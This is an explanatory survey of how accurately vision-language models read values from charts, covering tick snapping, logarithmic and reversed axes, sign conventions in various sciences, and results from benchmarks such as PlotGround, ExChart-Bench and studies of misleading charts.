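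A reader can also find the position correctly and then convert it as if the axis were linear. Halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis is 316, but the linear formula gives 550. For the point at 252.59, which lies 40% of the way up that decade, it gives 462. Zhang and colleagues found that models generally recognise a logarithmic axis but struggle to turn the position into a number, and an answer of 300 fits that finding better than 462 would. An answer of 300 could also come from rounding to the nearest tick, since logarithmic axes often have small ticks at 200 and 300, and 252.59 is above the halfway point between them, 245. A single answer isn't enough to tell whether the model misjudged the position or rounded it.

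Some plots show the logarithm of the data on an ordinary linear axis. Volcano plots, which are common in genetics, do this on both axes. Each point is a gene. Its horizontal position shows how much the gene's activity changed, usually as a base-2 logarithm, and its height shows the strength of the statistical evidence as −log₁₀ of a p-value or a similar measure. One PlotGround question asks for the height of the gene Hk2, which is 46.86. A 5% tolerance accepts any answer within 2.34 of this, but a difference of 2.34 on a base-10 logarithmic scale is a factor of about 220 in the underlying measure. The evidence for Hk2 is overwhelming anywhere in that range, but an answer that counts as correct may be useless to someone who wants the original number.

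### Tick snapping

Tick snapping means reporting the nearest labelled tick without estimating how far the value is from that tick. One bar in PlotGround has a value of 4.99, but the last label on the axis is 4, so the reader has to continue the scale by one more step. Eight of the sixteen models answered 4, which is about 20% too low. Three answered 5, and two gave 4.2 and 4.5. The other three were further off, with answers as high as 40.

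Zhang and colleagues examined a selection of errors by hand, so their examples don't show how many wrong answers come from snapping. But they point out that snapping makes accuracy depend on where the true value lies. For example, a model that snaps reads 4.02 almost perfectly and 4.4 badly.

Snapping can also look like moderate skill. Suppose the true values are spread evenly along an axis that starts at zero, and a reader always reports the nearest tick. The share of answers that count as correct would be:

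| Labels on the axis | Correct within 5% | Correct within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20% | 8% |
| 0, 1, 2 and so on to 10 | 50% | 20% |

On the axis with eleven labels, a reader who never interpolates gets half the values right at the usual 5% tolerance. Most of the correct readings are near the top of the axis, where 5% of the value is a larger share of the gap between ticks.

Snapping to ticks may also be one reason that answers in MeasureBench cluster at multiples of ten. The true readings don't cluster this way, so the clustering must come from the model. But a general habit of writing round numbers would produce the same pattern, even if the model ignored the ticks.

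Prompts differ on whether to interpolate. The automatically extracted instructions in *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* tell a model not to estimate between lines. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) describes a program for extracting data from scientific figures whose prompt tells the model to interpolate values from the nearest ticks. Carstensen did not test that prompt. A different detailed prompt changed two Claude models' scores on synthetic bar and line charts by half a point or less compared with a two-sentence request, too little to distinguish from chance.

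### Rebuilding true values from authors' data

PlotGround measures how often models get such values right on real figures. Zhang and colleagues took the figures from preprints posted in 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers, because biologists often deposit the data behind their figures. They calculated the reference values from the data files that the preprints' authors had released.

The difficulty is that a data file rarely says which of its numbers appear in which part of a figure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this out in three stages:

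1. It matched figures to the tables that might contain their data, using captions, the text of the paper and the contents of the tables.
2. It checked each panel and wrote a recipe for recalculating the plotted values from particular rows and columns.
3. It ran the recipe, chose a mark in the panel and wrote a question about its value, such as the mean head-twitch count at a dose of 1 mg/kg.

In the second stage, the agent kept a panel only if a recipe of simple operations, such as selecting rows, averaging or taking a logarithm, would reproduce its values. It rejected panels that printed the exact values and panels where the link to the data was ambiguous, for example because the file held both raw and adjusted p-values. It found recipes for 3,894 of the 22,541 panels (17%), which led to 1,205 candidate questions.

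Four people then measured every target in WebPlotDigitizer and compared the result with the calculated value. They flagged 131 questions because the two values differed by more than 2%, the target was unclear or the figure was hard to read. A fifth person examined these, corrected some recipes and removed 86 questions, including eight where the figure didn't match its data. That left 1,119 questions from 1,066 preprints.

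### How precise current models are

Each of the sixteen models received the whole figure and a question about one panel, but not the paper's text. All ran at their default settings.

| Model | Within 5% | Within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.8% | 65.5% |
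| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Inkling | 50.3% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 50.3% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp | 28.6% | 17.0% |

The best model misreads about one value in eight by more than 5%, and the weakest misreads most of them. With 1,119 questions, the margin of error on the top score is about two percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring models may be due to chance. The test does not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, which did far better on Chartography in November than any model had in July.

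Every model loses between 11 and 24 points when the tolerance tightens from 5% to 2%. If the answers within 5% were spread evenly over that range, only 40% of them would also be within 2%. The actual share is 61% for Kimi K3 and 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose roughly correct answers are therefore usually quite precise.

The human check gives a rough idea of how accurate careful measurement can be. For 1,074 of the 1,205 candidate questions (89%), the reviewers' measurement was within 2% of the calculated value and they had no other objection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% on the final set, from which the reviewers had removed the faulty questions. The comparison isn't exact, since the reviewers, unlike the models, had software to calibrate the axes.

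Models that wrote more weren't consistently more precise. Kimi K3 produced an average of 5,545 tokens per question, including its reasoning, and answered 62.5% of questions to within 5%. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 105 tokens and answered 74.4% to within 5%. This compares different models, so it doesn't show how more reasoning would affect either one.

Precision also drops on simpler charts, but the size of the drop varies widely. In April and May 2026, Carstensen tested six models on 529 synthetic charts from PlotQA, most of them horizontal bar charts. The score combines the share of true values that a model recovers with the share of the values it gives that are correct.

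| Model | Within 5% | Within 2% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2% | 86.0% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.0% | 83.0% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.2% | 79.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74.0% | 64.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 55.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 56.7% | 42.9% | 31.7% |

At a tolerance of 5%, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look equally good. At 1% they are eight points apart.

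Whether a 5% error is acceptable depends on the use. Carstensen gives an example from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Two groups have means of 20 and 22 and a standard deviation of 5, so the standardised difference between them is (22 − 20) / 5 = 0.40. If a model misread the means by up to 5% in opposite directions, both readings would count as correct, but the calculated difference could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.82.

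### Which questions PlotGround leaves out

PlotGround has 423 questions on bar charts, 268 on volcano plots, 174 on scatter plots, 112 on box plots, 86 on line plots and only three on survival curves. Its scores therefore reflect how well models read bars and labelled points more than how well they follow a curve.

Among the five most common chart types, each of the sixteen models scored lowest on either scatter plots or volcano plots. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble finding the labelled point among many others. If so, they fail at the first step. A model that picks a neighbouring point can give an answer that is far off even if it measures that point perfectly.

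Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is probably easier than a random sample of figures because of how they built it. Within each panel, the agent chose the clearest target, preferring large marks with space around them. It also read the target from the figure and discarded the question if its reading was off by at least 15%, three times the 5% tolerance. This rule was meant to catch figures that the agent had matched to the wrong data, but it also removes questions that the agent misread. Both errors described above, 300 for 252.59 and 4 for 4.99, are larger than 15%, so if the agent had made either one, the question would not be in the benchmark.

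The agent that did this reading ran on Claude Sonnet 5, so the rule may favour that model and others that make the same mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 still came eighth. PlotGround also leaves out charts with printed values, which are easier, and this tends to lower scores. It draws only on biology papers that come with usable data. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 87.5% on PlotGround and 45.0% on Chartography, which favours hard questions, are not estimates of its accuracy on scientific figures in general.

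### Reading a whole chart into a table

Someone who wants to reuse a figure often needs all its values, so the model has to get the table's rows, columns and headings right as well as the numbers. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* tested the structure and the numbers separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned 200 charts from ChartQA into tables, and 194 of the tables had the correct structure.

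One test used 50 charts, each drawn once with the values printed on the marks and once without. When the model produced a whole table, its mean absolute percentage error was 1.3% with printed values and 7.2% without them. The errors were similar when it was asked for one value at a time, at 1.8% and 7.4%. Since both versions of a chart show the same data, the printed values must explain the difference. They let the model copy a number instead of estimating a position. Carstensen also found higher scores on charts with printed values, but the charts without them showed different data, so other differences between the charts could be responsible.

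The researchers then built ExChart-Bench, a set of 3,600 bar, line, scatter, pie and radar charts without printed values. A radar chart plots values along spokes from a centre. Together, the charts represent 33,757 numbers. The set includes 744 real charts, from which the researchers erased any printed values before measuring the data in WebPlotDigitizer. The other 2,856 charts are synthetic. Models receive a table with only the headings filled in, so the test mainly measures how well they read the numbers.

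Ordinary percentage errors explode near zero, so the benchmark divides each error by the largest absolute value in the chart, V_max. If rᵢ is the reading and vᵢ the true value, then

Adaptive MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |rᵢ − vᵢ| / V_max

An unusable answer counts as an error of 100%. On a linear axis, this measure is proportional to the visual distance between the reading and the true value. On a logarithmic axis, it understates serious mistakes. If the largest value is 10,000 and a model reads 1 as 10, the reading is off by a full decade, but the formula gives an error of only 0.09%.

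The table shows the average error for five of the general models tested. They date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

| Model | All charts | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 5.9% | 3.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
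| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 13.9% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.0% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 25.5% |

Scatter plots are among the easiest charts in ExChart-Bench but among the hardest in PlotGround. ExChart-Bench's scatter plots contain only about twelve numbers each, and the researchers removed charts with too many overlapping marks. This supports the view that crowding, rather than the scatter plot format itself, makes PlotGround's examples difficult.

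Models repeatedly smoothed over sudden spikes in line charts, overestimated small values near the centre of radar charts and misjudged pie slices larger than half the circle. They also often misread the values after a bar of zero height. Later numbers in a table tended to be less accurate than earlier ones. A model writes each number with access to its previous answers, and the researchers suggest that it estimates later marks partly by comparing them with earlier ones, so errors carry over.

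Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, reached a similar result on denser charts. They drew 1,000 charts from World Bank data, with no printed values and on average seven times as many data points as the charts in ChartQA. They divided each model's output into correct values and several types of error. Wrong labels made up at most 1.4% of any model's output. Wrong values made up 22.8% of GPT-5.1's output and 19% to 40% of the output of the other models in this analysis.

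But many of those models also left out data points, between 22% and 42% of the total. A table can have the right headings and still lack part of the curve. Such gaps are harder to see in ExChart-Bench because it gives models the empty cells to fill in. Scores also varied by chart type. On a scale where 100 is a perfect table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.2 on grouped bars and 79.2 on area charts, while GPT-5.1 scored 67.9 and 29.5.

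### Training a model to read coordinates

ExChart-Bench also trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B to read charts more precisely. In the first stage, the model had to give the coordinates of a single point on a set of axes. It saw 80,000 of these images, half with ordinary axes and half with polar ones, which locate a point by its angle and distance from the centre. In the second stage, the model learned to turn complete charts into tables, using 50,000 synthetic examples. The training adjusted the last four layers of the vision encoder and the whole adapter, and added a small set of trainable weights to the language model.

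| Training | All charts | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 25.5% |
| Single points only | 11.2% | 21.9% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Tables only | 5.9% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Both stages | 4.9% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 3.2% |

After both training stages, the small model had a lower average error than any of the larger models tested. Most of the improvement came from training on tables. Adding an earlier stage of training on single points reduced the overall error by about one more percentage point. It nearly halved the error on bar charts and reduced it on radar charts, but slightly increased it on line, pie and scatter charts.

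Part of the gain came from better-formed tables rather than more accurate reading of positions. Before training, 10.4% of the model's tables had the wrong shape or format, and each of these counted as a 100% error. After training, fewer than 1% had this problem. The synthetic charts in the benchmark also came from the same generator as the training examples, which gave the trained model an advantage over the others. The researchers don't consider an average error of 4.9% low enough for extraction without human checking.

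DePlot, a 2023 model with only 282 million parameters, specialises in converting charts to tables. Its developers trained it partly on charts from PlotQA. When Carstensen tested it on other PlotQA charts, it tied with Gemini 3 Flash at a tolerance of 1%. Among the values it got right within 5%, its median error was 0.05%, compared with 0.12% to 0.98% for the general models. Some of this precision may come from data that PlotQA's training and test charts share. But on box plots from another collection, DePlot scored 24.8%, mainly because it returned a single number for each box instead of the median, quartiles and other values.

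MeasureBench tests more directly whether training on synthetic images carries over to real ones, by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,900 synthetic pictures of instruments in two ways. Training the model to reproduce the correct answers raised its accuracy on synthetic images from 10.9% to 29.7% but lowered it on real photographs from 14.6% to 12.5%. Reinforcement learning, which let the model try its own answers and rewarded correct ones, raised accuracy to 35.2% on synthetic images and 19.7% on photographs. The peaks at multiples of ten also became smaller.

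## Misread signs, reversed axes and field conventions

A reader can locate a mark to the nearest pixel and still report a loss as a gain. Series A on the invented plot starts at −8, and a reader could report that value as positive by missing a printed minus sign, misplacing the zero line, or getting the direction of the axis wrong. Readers tend to expect values to increase upward or to the right, but some axes run the other way.

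### Three mistakes that change a sign

A missed minus sign replaces a value v with its absolute value |v|. Positive values stay as they are.

Misplacing the zero line shifts every value by the same amount. For example, some readers take the bottom of the frame for zero even when the axis extends below zero. On the invented plot, the bottom tick is −20, so this mistake makes every reading 20 too high.

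The calibration formula shows what happens when a reader gets the direction wrong. The number of data units per pixel is

k = (v_b − v_a)/(p_b − p_a)

and moving a mark by Δp pixels changes its value by kΔp. Reversing the axis exchanges v_a and v_b, so k becomes (v_a − v_b)/(p_b − p_a), which is −k. Every rise turns into a fall of the same size, and the slope of every line changes sign. If v_a and v_b are the values at the two ends of the axis, the reader reports

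v′ = v_a + v_b − v

On the invented plot the ends are 20 and −20, so v′ is simply −v.

| Reading of series A | Reported value | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | v | −8 | +4 | +12 |
| Missed minus sign | \|v\| | +8 | +4 | −4 |
| Bottom of the frame taken for zero | v + 20 | +12 | +24 | +12 |
| Axis direction reversed | −v | +8 | −4 | −12 |

All three mistakes make the start positive, but only the misplaced zero line preserves the rise of 12 units. A reader can distinguish the other two only if the series includes a positive value, because |v| and −v are equal for negative values, and both mistakes then give the same readings on this axis.

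Missed minus signs on tick labels, like the one in the Scatteract example, can make an ordinary axis look reversed. Suppose the labels from bottom to top are −30, −20 and −10. A reader who misses all three signs gets 30, 20 and 10, which looks like an evenly spaced axis whose values increase downward. Missing only one sign makes the spacing uneven, which reveals the mistake.

Asking for a single value may not reveal that a model has read an axis backwards. On an axis from 0 to 100, the model would read 20 as 80, but it would read 49 as 51, which is within 5% of the true value. A benchmark that asked only about marks near the middle of the axis would count such readings as correct. Asking whether the line rises or falls would expose the mistake.

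On a logarithmic axis, the same exchange applies to the logarithms, which gives v′ = v_a × v_b / v. If the axis runs from 1 to 1,000, a reader who gets the direction wrong reports 10 as 100. The exponents in the axis labels can also have minus signs. A reader who misses the one in 10⁻³ reports 10³, which is a million times too large but still has the right sign.

Neither studies of misleading charts nor overall accuracy scores such as PlotGround's give a rate for sign errors on negative values. The studies measure errors on reversed axes, which can't stand in for sign errors because a model may copy every minus sign correctly and still get the direction wrong. The accuracy scores don't separate missed minus signs from other wrong answers. Individual answers show only that models can get the sign right. For example, *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of plots from quantum-computing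 experiments, includes an answer in which GPT-5.4 gave two voltages as −0.86 and 1.15, where the reference values were −0.85 and 1.15.

### Axes that run backwards by custom

Many reversed axes are not meant to deceive anyone. Astronomers give the brightness of stars in magnitudes, and brighter objects have smaller magnitudes. If F₁ and F₂ are the amounts of light received from two stars, their magnitudes differ by

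m₁ − m₂ = −2.5 log₁₀(F₁/F₂)

so a star that is 100 times brighter has a magnitude 5 lower. Plots of brightness over time usually put small magnitudes at the top, so that the curve goes up when the object brightens. For a supernova that goes from magnitude 18 to magnitude 13, "it rises" is the right answer to a question about brightness and the wrong answer to a question about magnitude. The brightest objects have negative magnitudes. Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, is at about −1.5, and a reader who misses the minus sign makes it about 16 times too faint.

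In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules, the horizontal axis shows the chemical shift in parts per million, increasing from right to left. Traces of ordinary chloroform in a common solvent produce a peak at 7.26, a little to the left of the tick labelled 7. A reader who measures the distance from that tick accurately but assumes that values increase to the right gets 6.74, an error of 7%. Snapping to the nearest tick would give 7, an error of less than 4%, so a 5% tolerance would accept this rougher reading and reject 6.74.

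Oceanographers and geologists often plot depth downward, with the surface at the top. Suppose the water cools from 20 °C at the surface to 5 °C at 1,000 metres. With temperature on the horizontal axis, the curve runs from the upper right to the lower left. A reader who assumes the vertical axis increases upward will conclude the water gets warmer with depth. Some plots of the same data instead show height relative to the surface, with −1,000 at the bottom of an ordinary axis. The curve looks the same, but the correct reading at the bottom is 1,000 if the axis title says depth and −1,000 if it says height.

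### Signs that depend on a choice

Other fields have no single convention, so even a perfectly calibrated axis doesn't settle what a sign means. Differential scanning calorimetry measures how much heat a sample absorbs or releases as its temperature changes. Some laboratories plot heat release upward and others downward. An upward peak can therefore mean that the sample is crystallising, which releases heat, or melting, which absorbs it. Many plots have a small arrow marked "exo" to show the direction of heat release. A reader who overlooks the arrow can report the peak's height correctly but name the opposite process.

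Cyclic voltammetry, in which chemists sweep the voltage applied to a solution up and down and record the current, has two plotting conventions. In the one associated with IUPAC, the international chemistry union, oxidation currents are positive and potential increases to the right. In the older convention, common in the United States, reduction currents are positive and potential increases to the left. Switching between them rotates the curve 180 degrees. A reduction peak of 10 microamperes at −0.4 volts points down and has a value of −10 in the first convention, but points up and has a value of +10 in the second, while the potential stays at −0.4 volts. A reader can't tell which convention applies from the curve's shape, because a half-turn leaves its slopes unchanged.

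On a volcano plot, the sign of the horizontal value depends on which group the researchers put first. The logarithm of a ratio changes sign when the ratio is turned over:

log₂(A/B) = −log₂(B/A)

A log2 fold change of −2 means that a gene is a quarter as active in group A as in group B, while +2 means it is four times as active. Missing the minus sign therefore produces an error of a factor of 16. A reader who gets the number right but reverses the groups misjudges the gene's activity by the same factor, and a benchmark that scores only the number won't detect the mistake.

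### How reversed axes affect current and older models

Two groups have tested models on charts designed to mislead. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, drew 800 ordinary charts from real data, and a misleading version of each. They used eight designs, with 100 pairs for each:

- a value axis that doesn't start at zero;
- a stretched or flattened chart;
- two vertical axes with different scales;
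- an inverted vertical axis;
- a three-dimensional pie chart;
- bubbles whose sizes exaggerate the differences in the data;
- two kinds of mismatch between the type of chart and the type of data.

Ten models answered the same multiple-choice question about both versions of each chart, without any hint that a chart might be misleading. The answer choices formed a seven-point scale. For the inverted axis, the question was about the direction and strength of a trend. In one example, GPT-4o was given a chart with an inverted axis and answered that a rising quantity was falling.

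The inverted axis was the only design that significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Stretching or flattening the chart affected nine models, and shortening the value axis affected seven. The test measures whether answers changed, not how many were wrong, so a model that misread both versions of a chart in the same way would appear robust.

The follow-up study, by Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, measures the additional error. It again has 800 pairs in eight categories, with misleading colours on maps among the new designs. If G is the correct option on the seven-point scale, O the model's answer for the ordinary chart and M its answer for the misleading one, each pair contributes

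|M − G| − |O − G|

and the average over all pairs is the Deception Score. For trends, option 2 is a moderate decrease, option 4 no clear trend and option 6 a moderate increase. A model that gets the ordinary chart right and completely reverses a moderate increase contributes 4. The table gives the scores for the inverted axis alone.

| Model | Deception Score, inverted axis |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 |
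| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.09 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.43 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 2.61 |

On one design, eight of the ten models scored about 2 or more. No model scored above 1.80 on any other design. Larger size didn't reliably help, since the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did no better than the 8-billion one.

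These scores don't give the share of trends that a model reversed. Reversing a slight trend is an error of two steps, and reversing a moderate one is an error of four. A score of 2 could therefore mean that a model reversed every trend in a slight set or half the trends in a moderate set. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, the gap between the two Gemini models and the rest is too large to be explained by the scale, because all ten answered questions about the same charts.

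The results for the two Gemini models also show why the additional error is more informative here than a test for changed answers. In 2026, Mahbub and colleagues found that both models made larger errors on inverted axes, but neither model's answers changed by a statistically significant amount. Their test detects changes that are mostly in one direction. An inverted axis makes rising lines seem to fall and falling lines seem to rise, so the changes can partly cancel.

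*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about misleading charts with 17 kinds of design flaw, and on 124 questions about ordinary charts. Forty-two of the misleading charts came from the real world, including one that shows gun deaths in Florida on an axis that increases from top to bottom.

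On average, the models answered 26.4% of the questions about misleading charts correctly, barely more than the 25.6% expected from guessing. Their accuracy on ordinary charts was 23.8 points higher. People also do worse on misleading charts. Some of the questions came from CALVI, a test of how well people read misleading charts, where human accuracy is 80% for ordinary charts and 39% for misleading ones. The models averaged 52% and 24% on CALVI.

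Models averaged 28.1% accuracy on the 26 questions with an inverted axis. Individual scores ranged from 4% to 46%, with each question worth almost four percentage points. The best scores came from two versions of LLaVA, an early open model, which were the least accurate on ordinary ChartQA questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate on ChartQA, got 42%. A weaker model can score higher here because guessing sometimes picks the right option, while a model that reads the line's direction correctly but ignores the inverted axis will keep picking the wrong one.

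Models may have answered some questions correctly from general knowledge rather than from the charts. Tonglet and colleagues picked out 22 real-world questions that someone could answer this way. GPT-4o got 77% right with the chart and 50% without it. Such knowledge may partly explain why models did better on the real-world charts than on the artificial ones, though the real-world questions may also have been easier.

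Newer models do better overall. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.9% of questions about misleading charts, compared with 89.5% of those about ordinary charts. The paper gives these figures for all design flaws together, so they don't show how much newer models have improved on inverted axes.

### Replacing the misleading chart

Tonglet and colleagues also tested six ways to correct such misreadings on three open models that had done no better than guessing. Four keep the original chart and add to the prompt a warning about the specific flaw, the axis labels, a table of the data, or both the labels and the table. The model itself extracts the labels and the table from the chart.

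The other two methods replace the original chart. In table-based answering, the vision-language model extracts a table, and a separate language model answers from the table alone. In redrawing, the language model turns the extracted table into code for a new chart, and the vision-language model uses that chart to answer. The plotting software draws values increasing upward unless the code reverses the axis. If the code doesn't run, the vision-language model answers from the original chart.

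| What the model answers from | Qwen2-VL 7B | Ovis1.6 9B | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chart | 22.4% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Chart and warning | 23.1% | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| Chart and axis labels | 21.7% | 28.0% | 23.8% |
| Chart and table | 28.0% | 21.0% | 25.9% |
| Chart, table and axis labels | 28.0% | 23.8% | 25.2% |
| Table alone | 42.0% | 39.9% | 44.1% |
| Redrawn chart | 32.2% | 39.2% | 25.9% |

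Answering from the table alone raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points. Redrawing the chart significantly improved accuracy for two of the three models. None of the methods that kept the original chart made a significant difference, even though one of them supplied the same table. The models seem to have relied on the chart when it conflicted with the text.

The axis labels are the clearest case. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, InternVL2.5 extracted the axes correctly from 25 but answered 18 of those 25 questions wrongly. The other two models also answered most questions wrongly after extracting the axes correctly. One reason is that some flaws, such as three-dimensional effects, don't involve the labels. Another is that the model still has to apply the labels to the picture. The prompt asked for the vertical labels from bottom to top, so an inverted axis appears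 in the list only as numbers in descending order. The model has to notice the order, recognize that the axis is inverted and correct for the apparent direction of the line.

The gain of up to 19.6 points covers all 17 kinds of flaw, and inverted axes are among those that cause the most trouble for table-based answering. InternVL2.5 extracted a correct table from only 15.4% of the inverted-axis charts, compared with 81.0% of those with a shortened axis. The top of a bar still lines up with the right number on a shortened value axis, but a model that reads an inverted axis upside down puts the mistake into the table, and the language model that receives the table has no way to detect it. A chart redrawn from that table looks normal but shows the wrong trend.

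Two charts show the same CD shipments from 2017 to 2020, one with an ordinary axis and the other with an inverted one. InternVL2.5 extracted a different table from each.

| Year | One version | Other version | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50 | 33 | 83 |
| 2018 | 35 | 49 | 84 |
| 2019 | 30 | 53 | 83 |
| 2020 | 15 | 90 | 105 |

Shipments fall in one table and rise in the other. If the model had only read the inverted axis upside down, each pair would add up to the same number, because v′ = v_a + v_b − v. The first three pairs do, to within one unit, but the last doesn't, so reading the axis upside down probably isn't the only mistake.

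A wrong table doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Some questions need only the overall trend, which can be correct even when individual values are wrong. In other cases, the language model correctly answered that there was not enough information, but only because the extraction had lost data. Both help explain how the method can improve accuracy despite so many faulty tables.

On ordinary charts, answering from a table reduced accuracy by up to about nine points for two of the models, because the extraction introduced new errors. Redrawing caused no significant loss on these charts.

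Neither correction carries over directly to stronger models. Tonglet and colleagues tried both on GPT-5 mini, which answered 53.2% of the questions about misleading charts correctly without them. When the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B answered from GPT-5 mini's tables instead, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and by 20.1 points on ordinary ones. Redrawing changed each figure by about three points. The drop with tables is probably due more to Qwen2.5-7B than to the tables themselves, since the experiment didn't let GPT-5 mini answer from its own table.

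Mahbub and colleagues had more success with a method that keeps the chart. The model first writes a structured description of the chart's type, data values and axis properties, then answers using both the description and the chart. This lowered the overall Deception Score for eight of the ten models. On inverted axes, the score fell from 1.97 to 1.35 for GPT-4o and from 2.11 to 0.95 for Qwen3-VL 32B, so much of the problem remained.

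This seems to contradict the finding that adding information to the prompt doesn't help, but the models are newer and the description gives more detail about the axes than a list of labels does. It also has an optional field for visual warnings, which is something of a hint even though the prompt never mentions deception. A lower Deception Score doesn't necessarily mean better reading, because the score is a difference and would also fall if the method made answers about the ordinary charts worse.

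### Noticing a reversed axis and using it

Some models recognise an inverted axis unprompted. In the 2025 study, Mahbub and colleagues reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations for 100 charts and found that it had identified the inversion in 79. None of the open models' explanations mentioned it.

A model can recognise an inverted axis and still give the wrong answer. In one example from the 2026 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both noted the inversion when describing a chart. Pro then correctly reported a rising trend, but Flash relied on the line's apparent direction. Tonglet and colleagues had found the same failure with correctly extracted axes, but Flash is a newer model and had explicitly stated that the axis was inverted.

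In *When Visuals Aren't the Problem* (March 2026), Lalai, Shah and colleagues asked models to name what was wrong with a chart. They used 3,015 pairs of charts and captions, with charts from social media and other real sources. They gave the models definitions of seven chart design errors, including an inverted axis, and asked them to list those that applied or answer that none did.

The table gives two measures of how well a model detects design errors. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reports. A perfect F1 score is 1. An exact match requires the model's full list of errors to be correct.

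| Model | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.63 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.47 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.29 | 38% |

The exact-match scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "none" would get about 47% exactly right. By Lalai and colleagues' count, 1,404 of the 3,015 charts in their dataset have no design error. Of the models in the table, only Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than that program would, and not by much. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores far lower because it often reports errors that aren't there, a problem Lalai and colleagues found across the models.

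Models can often name a design error from a list, but they raise many false alarms. These scores combine all seven errors, and an inverted axis may be easier or harder to spot than the others. False alarms are a particular problem for scientific figures, because a model that has learned to treat every inverted axis as a flaw would flag a normal plot of stellar magnitudes, where the axis is inverted by convention.

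### Rules that the chart does not state

Tick labels give some sign of the conventions for magnitudes and chemical shifts, but other conventions don't show there, and a reader has to know them from the field. QCalEval shows that seeing a pattern can be very different from knowing what it means. Its plots come from the routine experiments that keep a quantum computer's settings correct. Cao and colleagues tested 18 models on 243 samples from 22 kinds of experiment. For the interpretation questions, they supplied a short text on what the experiment measures and what a successful result looks like.

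Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model overall, scored 88.5% for describing the plots. But it sorted only 57.2% of them correctly into four broad outcomes, such as expected behaviour or a fault in the apparatus, and gave the right specific diagnosis for 71.2%. Most mistakes were too optimistic. Across all the models, 60.7% of the plots that called for better settings were labelled "expected behaviour".

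In one example, the plot shows an oscillation that grows and shrinks in strength. A specialist would conclude that two nearby frequencies are present and that a single-frequency fit can't be trusted. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described the plot as having clear oscillations, but reported a success. In another example, two panels show points split between two clusters in nearly the same proportions, 80 to 20 and 76 to 24. The second panel should look different, because the experiment was supposed to change the state of the quantum bit in between. GPT-5.4 identified two clusters in each panel and also reported a success.

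Examples helped the strongest models a great deal. When the prompt included one labelled plot for each possible diagnosis, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 60.5% to 89.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.2% to 89.8%. Much of what they had lacked must therefore have been knowledge that a few examples could supply. But the same examples lowered the score of Qwen3.5-9B by 18.4 points. It and several other open models did worse with many example images than with one.

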